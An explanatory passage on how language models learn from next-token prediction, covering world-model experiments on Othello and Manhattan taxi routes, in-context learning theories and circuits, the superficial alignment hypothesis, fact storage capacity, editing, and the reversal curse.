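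The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves. In their main dataset, a program had chosen each move at random from the legal ones. If 10 of the 40 empty squares are legal moves, a model that keeps track of the discs can give each a probability of one tenth, for a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A model that tracks only which squares are empty has to spread its probability over all 40, for a loss of log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits.

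Probes could recover most of the board from the activations. The team then changed the activations until the probe classified a chosen disc as the other colour, and the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the model could not have been recalling a similar game. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple linear probes also work if they classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

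Like the copied activations in Kallini and colleagues' experiment, these interventions show that the model uses the information, which a probe alone cannot do.

### Good directions from a bad map

A model can predict well without consistently keeping track of the situation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of all states. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered all the rules if it gives probability to exactly the legal moves in every state, but a model that is nearly right about the next move may still be far from recovering them.

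A better test therefore looks further ahead. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both. Vafa and colleagues applied this to Manhattan, with start and end points from real taxi rides. A training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east". One set of models trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes through streets with randomly altered lengths, and a third on random walks. The table gives percentages:

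| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds location | Same state, same continuations | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 1% detours | Valid trips, 10% detours | Valid trips, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, lengths altered | 100 | 92 | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. Yet when two routes with the same destination reached the same intersection, it allowed the same continuations only 10% of the time. In the detour test, when the researchers replaced one in a hundred of the model's turns with another legal turn, nearly a third of the trips failed.

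They also drew the map implied by the routes of the random-walk model, the best of the three. Some of its streets point in impossible directions, and others would need flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan. The model's mistakes were therefore not just occasional slips from an otherwise correct map.

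Shortest routes never include detours, so training on them doesn't penalize bad behaviour after one. This explains much of the difference in the table, because random walks cover far more of the city in far more ways. The random-walk model was also larger and had about 40 times as much training text as the one trained on shortest routes. But the lack of detours doesn't explain the inconsistency between two routes to the same place, because a perfect predictor of shortest routes would continue both in the same way.

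Training data had the same effect in Othello. The model that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on these tests and completed nearly perfect games after detours. Their model trained on championship games failed at once, though the two models had looked similar on the older tests.

Eight large language models, including GPT-4, also solved small seating puzzles well but handled equivalent sets of clues inconsistently. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but gave consistent continuations in only 21% of cases. The highest consistency score in the paper's table is 53%, although its text gives the maximum as 40%. Stronger models have since replaced all eight, and several had been post-trained, so these results are weaker evidence about next-token prediction than the taxi routes.

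### Planets without gravity

The same research group later studied what a model carries over from prediction to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. The model predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits from their shapes, before Isaac Newton explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. The researchers asked whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law that it could use on a new task.

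The researchers fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's answers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The same program found the correct law every time when it was run on the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

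The task may partly explain the failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but that mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the training sequences contain little information about it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates the cause, which it treats as unsolved. Earlier work had recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, using a network with his laws of motion built in.

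Vafa and colleagues gave every Othello board a random label and fine-tuned models to predict the labels from a few examples. A model that organises games by their boards should predict the same label for two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.703 on this test, and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained models instead grouped together different boards with the same legal moves. Models fine-tuned to write out the board often produced one that had discs in the wrong places but still allowed exactly the right next moves.

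The factorisation theory suggests why this might happen. Zhao's thesis, *The implicit geometry of language* (2025), proves that, under the theory's assumptions, contexts with the same set of possible next words get vectors that point in the same direction. Any other difference between those contexts can matter only through later tokens. Real transformers are not bound by these assumptions and do have to predict the later tokens, but they seem to have a similar tendency to keep only what they need to predict the next one.

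These findings are consistent with the earlier interventions on Othello models, which showed that a model uses information about discs to choose its next move. The 2025 experiments tested what a model relies on when it has to learn something new from a few examples, and a board representation that helps it choose the next move may be of little use there.

### Whether form alone can yield meaning

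Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no system trained only on text can learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. The training text contains the expressions but not the intentions or the things they are about, so a learner has only one side of the relation.

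Bender and Koller's best-known illustration has two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages without ever seeing what they are about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the objects they refer to.

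The argument makes a claim about reference, that the octopus's words are not about bears, and infers a prediction about ability, that the octopus will fail to give useful advice. Either could be true without the other, and the evidence has very different implications for each.

The prediction about ability has not held up well for language models, since current assistants give sensible answers to questions like the islander's. Post-training contributes to this, and a model trained on thousands of accounts of bears and sticks has much more to draw on than an octopus that has followed one correspondence. Even so, the islander gets usable advice from a system trained mainly on text. One explanation, from Christopher Potts, Julian Michael, and Merrill and colleagues, is that speakers try to be truthful and informative, so their text carries traces of which sentences contradict or follow from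 others. The results on entailment and on "let alone" show that models learn some of these relations, late and imperfectly. The taxi and planet models show that such an ability can be patchy even when the training loss is already low.

The loss does not measure reference, the link between words and the things they stand for. If we replace every token in a corpus with another, always in the same way, "bear" might become "teapot", and so on through the whole vocabulary. A network that treats tokens as arbitrary numbers faces the same training problem on both corpora and can reach the same loss, so the patterns alone do not determine which corpus is about bears.

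Some philosophers and linguists reply that a word's reference does not depend on patterns in the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because some people in his community could. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have suggested that a model's words might refer in a similar way, through the history of the text it trained on. On that view the two corpora differ after all, because only one came from people who had met bears. Others, including Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, argue that much of a word's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn without any contact with the thing the word names.

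Better test scores would not settle this disagreement, since both sides can accept the same scores. Bender and Koller's argument, as they stated it, does not cover a model trained on images as well as text, but someone would still have to explain how a picture of a bear makes the word "bear" refer to bears. Researchers can measure a model's inferential ability without answering that question, by testing one kind of inference at a time.

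## How models pick up task formats from ordinary text

A researcher who wants to test whether a base model can translate a sentence or answer a question has to write the task as a text for the model to continue. This works because ordinary text contains many examples of such tasks. A quiz page prints each question above its answer, a phrase book pairs sentences in two languages, many articles open with a summary, and programmers write comments describing the code underneath. These recurring layouts, called task formats, indicate what comes next.

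Suppose a page reads "key = clé, ship = navire, rope =", and the next word is "corde". A model that treats the page as English prose might give "corde" a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a loss of 13.3 bits. A model that recognises a list of French translations, but hasn't learned this one, can put most of its probability on French nouns. It might give "corde" 1 in 500, for a loss of 9.0 bits. A model that has also learned the translation might give it 4 in 5, for a loss of 0.3 bits. Recognising the format therefore reduces the loss by 4.3 bits, and learning the translation reduces it by another 8.6. Over a list of 200 such words, recognising the format alone saves more than 800 bits.

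### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first well-known test of this idea. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a general system has to model p(output | input, task), and that text can express all three parts. If a page contains a sentence and its French translation, a conventional translation system minimises its loss on the French only, while a language model minimises its loss on the whole page, including the French. A perfect predictor of such pages would therefore also predict their translations perfectly. Whether training can come close to perfect prediction is a practical question.

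GPT-2's training text came from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The team had removed pages in other languages, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes. But the English pages still contained translations in passing, such as a politician's French remark followed by "which translates as" and the English. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then did several tasks with no further training. All the scores below are out of 100, and most of them measure overlap with a reference answer:

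| Task | Signal in the prompt | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | "A:" at the end | 55 | 89 for people |
| Summarising news | "TL;DR:" after the article | 21.4 | 15.0 without the signal, 21.0 for three random sentences |
| French to English | Example pairs joined by "=" | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired sentences |
| General-knowledge questions | Example questions and answers | 4.1 | 30 to 50 for systems that search documents |

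The summaries show that a model can learn a task's format without doing the task well. Adding "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") raised the score by 6.4 points, so the model had clearly learned to treat it as a cue to summarise. But its summaries were still barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and made prompts with examples the standard way to use a base model. In what they called in-context learning, the model does a task from examples or instructions in the prompt while its weights stay the same. In one of their tests, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 had got 53% right, and Radford and colleagues noticed that most of its errors were reasonable continuations that could not end the sentence. Nothing in the prompt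 indicated that the passage was about to stop. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises. One example of this unusual format lowered GPT-3's score slightly, from 76% with no examples to 73%, but several examples raised it to 86%.

### Inference about the kind of document

Why would examples help a model that isn't learning anything new from them? Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that the examples tell the model what kind of document it is in. In a simplified form, their equation is

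p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks, or kinds of document, in the training text. For each task, p(task | prompt) is the probability of that task given the prompt, and p(output | task, prompt) is the probability that a document of that kind continues the prompt with this output.

Suppose a prompt starts in a way that gives a 1% chance of a question-and-answer list, and that every question-and-answer pair is 20 times as probable in such a list as elsewhere. By Bayes's rule, each pair multiplies the odds by 20, from 1:99 to 20:99, then 400:99 and 8,000:99. Suppose also that the correct answer to the next question has a probability of 0.9 in a list and 0.05 in other documents:

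| Pairs in the prompt | Probability of a list | Probability of the correct answer | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.06 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.89 | 0.2 |

The model's ability to answer questions inside a list is 0.9 from the start. The pairs only change how much weight that ability gets.

Having to infer the task adds very little to a model's average loss per token over a long document. If there are N equally likely tasks, the inequality behind Solomonoff's guarantee limits the model's total loss to log₂ N bits more than that of a model that knew the task from the beginning. With 1,024 tasks the limit is 10 bits, or 0.02 bits per token over 500 tokens. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) cites a bound of this form, log(N)/τ for a context of length τ.

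Real prompts don't look like training documents, which makes the inference harder. A biography might go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but a prompt goes from "Albert Einstein was German" to "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". That jump is improbable in any biography, so it can count as evidence for the wrong kind of document. If each jump reduced the evidence per pair from 20 to 5 in the example above, the probability of a list after three pairs would be 56% instead of 99%. Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the inference still succeeds if the evidence within each example outweighs the possible error from the jumps. Longer examples help because every token adds evidence, while each example still has only one jump. The inputs also count as evidence, even without the answers.

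In one experiment, researchers trained transformers and LSTMs on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, in which one of five random processes generated each document. The models did better with more examples in the prompt and with longer ones. Changing the order of four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and GPT-3 was also known to be sensitive to order. Examples didn't help when all the training documents came from a single process, or when the prompts came from processes that were absent from the training text.

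This last failure limits the theory, because people give language models tasks that probably no training document contains. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a rival account by Michael Hahn and Navin Goyal, in which models combine familiar patterns into new tasks. A different objection is that real models don't update their predictions as Bayes's rule requires. If the order of examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian model's predictions should on average stay the same when it sees further examples drawn from those predictions, because such examples add no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests for this property, called the martingale property, and *AutoElicit* (2024) describes the outcome as evidence that language models violate it. Bayes's rule is therefore best read as a description of what the training loss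 rewards, which actual models approximate, sometimes poorly.

### Parallel phrases and bursty text

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, argue that models learn to follow task formats mostly from pairs of phrases in the same document that follow a similar template. These pairs are much more common than lists of questions and answers, which are a small part of the web. The paper's example is a medical abstract that mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and, some lines later, "Infant mortality in 2013". A model can use the first phrase to predict a year at the end of the second.

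To find such pairs, the team trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on the earlier phrases and checked whether it got better at predicting the later phrase. The two phrases were 343 tokens apart on average. The team then took the later phrases whose prediction improved most, replaced the last token of each with a random one, and trained GPT-2 models further on the altered text. In-context accuracy, measured above chance, fell by 51% on average. Replacing the same number of tokens at random positions lowered it by only 2%. Accuracy still fell by 38% when the team left exact repetitions intact, so repetition explains only part of the effect.

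After fine-tuning on each task, the models reached almost the same accuracy whichever tokens the team had replaced. The replacements had therefore impaired the models' use of examples in the prompt but not their capacity to do the tasks.

The experiment has two weaknesses as an explanation of where the ability comes from. First, the models already had the ability, and the random tokens taught them that templates in a document are unreliable, which is different from never having seen templates. Second, the effect was smaller in larger models. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 52% in the model with 345 million parameters and by 38% in the largest, which had 1.6 billion.

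In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues pointed to another property of text, which is that words are bursty. "Harpoon", for example, is missing from most documents and frequent in a few. In their experiments with sequences of labelled images, transformers learned to use the context when items came in bursts and when there were many rare classes. This makes sense in terms of loss, since a rare item that has just appeared is easier to look up in the context than to store in the weights. But as Chen and colleagues note, those training sequences already resembled prompts with examples, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary prose.

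### Copying circuits and task vectors

The best-known candidate for how a network carries out the inference is the induction head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another, and this mechanism uses two of them. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Harkness" and later reaches "Captain" again. A head in an early layer has already marked the position of "Harkness" as coming after "Captain". A head in a later layer finds the position with that mark and raises the probability of "Harkness" as the next word.

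In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning. The heads form during a short stretch of training, when models also become much better at predicting tokens late in a document than tokens near its start. Removing the heads from small models undid much of this gain. However, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, not by success on tasks.

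Plain copying cannot complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. For such tasks, two other research groups found attention heads whose output represents the task. Averaging this output over many prompts for the same task gives a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations often makes the model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

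Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Because some heads do both jobs to a degree, they also tested removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads, and the reverse. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads alone reduced accuracy on 19 tasks no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads alone reduced it sharply, and the gap grew with model size. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Much of the apparent conflict arose because researchers used "in-context learning" to refer to two different abilities.

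Induction heads might still be a necessary step in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that the copying done by induction heads helps a network learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing the reward for copying. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one, they left out of the loss every token that completed a pair already in the context (31.7% of all tokens). That model's accuracy at repeating random sequences dropped by 66%. In a shorter control run, leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

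They then gave both models 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce for itself. In some of these tasks only a few answers are possible, so the right one often turns up in the examples by chance. A second version of the test excluded such examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| | Ordinary training | Copying unrewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |

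Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training. The more abstract kind of in-context learning therefore does not require the sudden arrival of copying, at least at this size. The modified model still had some weak induction heads, so a little copying may be enough to help. The main comparison used only one training run per condition, although a pair of larger models showed a similar trend.

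Copying does matter where the task consists of repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on artificial token sequences, and their performance fell to chance without their induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with models that gain layers during training or pass through the same layers repeatedly. The latter two depended more on induction heads than the ordinary transformer did, but in all three, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads. The best current evidence therefore suggests that function-vector heads matter more for most tasks in larger models, meaning those with a few billion parameters. Nobody has published comparable ablations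 of the biggest commercial systems.

Inference about the document and copying circuits may be two solutions to the same prediction problem. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, in which each state depends only on the one before. With few processes, the network stored all of them and used the context to identify the current one, as in the theory of Xie and colleagues. With many, it formed an induction head and counted what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which also worked for processes outside the training set. With an intermediate number, the network first counted and then, with more training, switched to identifying stored processes. Identification needs less context than counting, but the network must store every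 process. These results suggest why networks trained on only five processes failed on new ones, and why a model trained on the whole web might do better.

### Random labels

If the examples in a prompt mainly identify the task, wrong answers in them should do little harm. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the examples' labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Performance dropped only slightly across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. It depended mainly on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of input and the overall layout. Even using random English words as labels worked better than leaving labels out when the model had no other way to tell what the possible labels were.

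Models can learn from how inputs are paired with labels, although many people concluded that they don't. Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that this depends on model size. When they reversed all the labels, small models went on answering by the usual meaning of the words, while large ones tended to follow the reversed labels. The type of task matters too. The labels "positive" and "negative" suggest the task even when they are assigned wrongly, whereas a list of countries with the wrong cities could fit many different tasks. Most of the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt used have open answers, such as the capital of a country. They treat prompts with shuffled answers as uninformative, and in most of their models, adding a function vector to such a prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

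Bayesian inference can produce both outcomes. Suppose each label has a 90% chance of being right in a genuine list of film reviews and a 50% chance in a list with random labels. A prompt with eight right and eight wrong labels is then about 3,500 times as probable under the random list. But people hardly ever publish reviews with random labels. If genuine lists are 10,000 times as common, they remain the better guess by almost 3 to 1, and the model should keep giving correct labels. With 32 examples in the same proportions, a random list would be by far the better guess. A model that makes fuller use of the evidence should therefore be more sensitive to wrong labels, which fits the finding about size.

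### Why a base model may answer a question with more questions

The same equation explains why the early GPT model responded to a request about the moon landing with a request about gravity. A bare question could begin many kinds of document. Suppose that half of these documents are exam papers and other lists of questions, 30% are forum posts where the writer goes on to explain the problem, and 20% give an answer next. Even if the answers in that last group are right 95% of the time, the model will produce a correct answer only 19% of the time. Most of its failures will come from continuing another kind of document, not from getting the answer wrong. Putting "A:" after the question, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, rules out most of the alternatives.

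Instruction tuning makes this unnecessary. Its requests and responses usually come with special markers that occur nowhere else. After enough examples, the markers make it almost certain that the text is a request followed by a helpful response, whatever the request looks like. The web contains curt, joking and rambling answers as well as careful ones, so the examples also select a manner of answering. On the Syntax-Knowledge account, learning a new format takes little data because there is little to learn.

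### Whether post-training adds ability

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model called LIMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Based on this result, the team proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026) and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

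Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues also found that alignment training mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words, and that a base model behaves much more like an assistant with a few restyled examples in its prompt. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to separate these surface changes from the rest. It finds that they account for a significant portion of what alignment changes, particularly on safety and detoxification tasks, but not all of it.

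Human judges' preferences are also a poor test of the hypothesis, because people reward a good format. Raghavendra and colleagues measured performance on tasks instead. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports that, on many of these tasks, models kept improving well after a handful of examples would have taught them the format.

Reinforcement learning has produced the largest gains. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had raised a base model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% by rewarding correct final answers. This is hard to explain as ordinary format selection, since a question-and-answer layout contains no mathematics. But later that year Yang Yue and colleagues reported that several base models solved at least as many problems as their trained versions when allowed many attempts. A base model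 that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training may therefore be making the base model's rare correct solutions common.

For a user who gets one attempt, going from 2% to 70% is in practice a new ability. Whether it counts as one in theory depends on the definition, and critics and supporters of the hypothesis have often used different ones. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposes to settle this with algorithmic information theory, by measuring how complex a task remains for someone who already has the model's weights. This measure fits the comparison with code length, because it treats an adaptation as superficial to the extent that few extra bits are enough to specify it. By that standard, a reply format is clearly superficial. A method of proof that the base model almost never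 uses could also be superficial if a short instruction is enough to bring it out, but not if the model needs long training to find it.

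## Why learned facts do not behave like database records

A language model must both recognise a list of French translations and have learned that "rope" is "corde" to complete the list correctly. It learns other facts in the same way. A database could store the capital of France as a record with three fields: France, capital, Paris. A language model instead has weights that give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is".

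Researchers have partly worked out how a transformer computes its predictions. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues showed that its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, work roughly like a memory with keys and values. One matrix of weights detects patterns in the activations, and a second adds a vector for each detected pattern, which raises the scores of certain tokens. Unlike a database key, however, each of these keys is a pattern of activations that depends on the wording of the prompt, and each weight contributes to many facts.

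### Storing a fact and retrieving it

Web text makes it hard to study how language models store facts, because nobody knows exactly which facts it contains or how often each appears. For *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) therefore invented 100,000 people. They described each person with the same six attributes that Pan and colleagues later used for their own invented people, and turned each record into a short biography with template sentences. They then trained networks on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about some of the people, and tested them on questions about the others.

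In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), networks trained on a single biography of each person answered only 9.7% of the questions about those people correctly. When the same facts appeared in five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in random order, the networks answered over 96.6% correctly.

The training loss suggests why learned facts do not behave like database records. Suppose the only biography of Anya Forger gives her birth date, birth city, university and subject before her employer. Training then rewards the network for predicting the employer from all of that text together. A question about her employer contains only her name, and the network was never trained to predict the employer from the name alone. If the biography's sentences are shuffled during training, the employer sometimes comes directly after the name, so the network has to link the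 two.

Mixing questions into the training text from the start made varied wording less important, and accuracy exceeded 85% even with only one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this mixed training to studying to pass the test. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a later study that adapts the same biographies, also treats varied wording as crucial for knowledge that goes beyond memorised text. Famous facts appear on the web in many wordings, but an obscure fact may appear only in the wording of one press release that fifty sites have copied.

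### Capacity in bits per parameter

Researchers can also use invented facts to measure how much a network stores. In the later version of the biographies, a birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits. The birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun take about 32 more, and the place of work takes none because it follows from the employer. Identifying which 100,000 of the 160 million possible names are in use adds about 12 bits per person, for a total of about 60.

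Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, compared such totals with the number of parameters and estimated a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, which here means 30 parameters per person. Networks of many shapes and sizes levelled off near that figure after 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, so the networks were using a quarter of the raw storage, which makes it unlikely that each weight holds one fact. Networks without any feed-forward layers came close to the same limit, so facts do not have to be stored in those layers.

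At an estimated 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and a large stock of textbooks contain. But real training text is much less favourable for storing knowledge. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, networks stored about a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge after 100 exposures to it as they did without the junk. The 2-bit estimate also depends on the method used. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter using a different definition of memorisation.

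### Rare facts

In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents in real training text that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about a quarter of the questions that had ten such documents and more than half of those that had ten thousand. When the team removed relevant documents and retrained a smaller model, its accuracy fell, so the number of documents was at least part of the cause of the difference.

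Larger models recall rarer facts, but the gains are slow. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of parameters by about the same factor. This relationship accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy among 93 models. At a given size, newer models did no better on these questions than older ones, although they have improved greatly on reasoning benchmarks.

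The fit between size and accuracy probably looks better than it should. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which builds some of that link into the test. Even so, a model's score predicts its size only to within a factor of about three. The more interesting result is that models of the same size have not improved, which makes sense if a founding year takes about nine bits to store whatever the training method.

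### What a database guarantees

The designer of a database can declare that each country has exactly one capital, and the database will then reject a second. A language model is instead trained to assign probabilities to all the possible next words. In its training text, "Marie Curie was born in" may be followed by "Warsaw", "Poland" or "1867", and the model minimizes its loss by giving each a probability that matches how often it follows. Likewise, when documents disagree about a fact, the model minimizes its loss by dividing the probability between their answers.

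A database can also report that it has no entry. A language model's probabilities have to add up to 1, and biographies that say "was born on" nearly always continue with a date. A network that has not stored the date therefore minimises its loss by spreading its probability over plausible dates, with very little left for text saying that the date is unknown. The flat distribution is a sign that the fact is missing, but it is not visible in the output, because decoding picks one date and presents it in the same way as a stored one. For facts that occur only once in the training text, some error is unavoidable under certain conditions. Li gives an example involving Hackergame, a Chinese hacking contest. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly said that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

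A database can record the source and date of each fact in two extra columns. In training, a sentence changes a language model's weights in the same way whether it comes from an encyclopedia or a forum, unless the text itself identifies the source. Models can use that information when it is present. In their junk experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token, much like a website's name, in front of all the useful text, and the loss of capacity shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token helped the model store facts, but it did not attach a source to each one. Researchers have to estimate afterwards which documents contributed to an answer, using influence functions, which approximate how the output would change if a document were added to the training text.

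Dates cause a similar problem. Suppose 900 pages name a town's previous harbour master and 100 name the new one, all in the present tense with no date. A model gets the lowest loss by giving the previous one a probability of 0.9, although every page was accurate when it was written. Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's knowledge of a subject often stops well before its official cutoff date, partly because recent web collections contain a lot of old text. Mentioning the year in the prompt can help if enough of the training text also mentioned it.

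### Editing a fact

When someone corrects a database record, every query that uses it returns the new answer. Training a language model on "The harbour master is Ruiz" raises the probability of "Ruiz" in that context, but it may not change the model's answer to "Who decides where ships may anchor?" The loss is computed only on the training sentence, so whether the other answer changes depends on how much the two predictions rely on the same parts of the network.

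In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a more direct method, which calculates a small change to the weights of one feed-forward layer. In one example, they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then answered several related prompts consistently. But Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, point out that such edits work in only one direction. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested the wider effects with about 5,000 edits and found that the methods of the time failed to consistently update other facts that depended on the changed one. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights.

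### Why "A is B" need not teach "B is A"

A database that links Daphne Barrington to a film she directed can find the film from her name or her name from the film. For a language model these are two separate predictions. Write A for "Daphne Barrington" and B for "the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The loss on the sentence "A is B" is

−log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is)

The reverse question depends on p(A | B is), which does not appear in this sum. Bayes's rule might seem to connect the two, since

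p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B)

But that equation needs a single distribution over pairs of people and descriptions, which stays the same whichever comes first in the sentence. A language model has a distribution over strings, and "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings. Suppose a corpus describes 30 people, always with the name first. A model can give the right description a probability of 1 after each name, and give each of the 30 names a probability of 1/30 after any description. It has no loss on the descriptions in its training text. Its loss would be 4.9 bits for each name it had to predict from a description, but the corpus contains no examples in that order.

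A perfect predictor of all human text would do better than this. As Berglund and colleagues note, a fact stated in one order is more likely than a random statement to appear in the reverse order too. Training rewards a model for using this regularity only when the reverse order appears in the training text, and storing the reverse order separately earns the same reward.

### The reversal experiments

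Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts of this kind, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. For half of the tested facts the name always came first, and for the other half the description did. The largest version gave these percentages of correct answers to new questions:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
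| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one when it saw the description. Larger models did no better than small ones, and neither changing the training settings nor adding other facts in both orders helped. Models easily reversed a fact when it was in the prompt, so they could make the inference, but training had not applied it to the stored fact.

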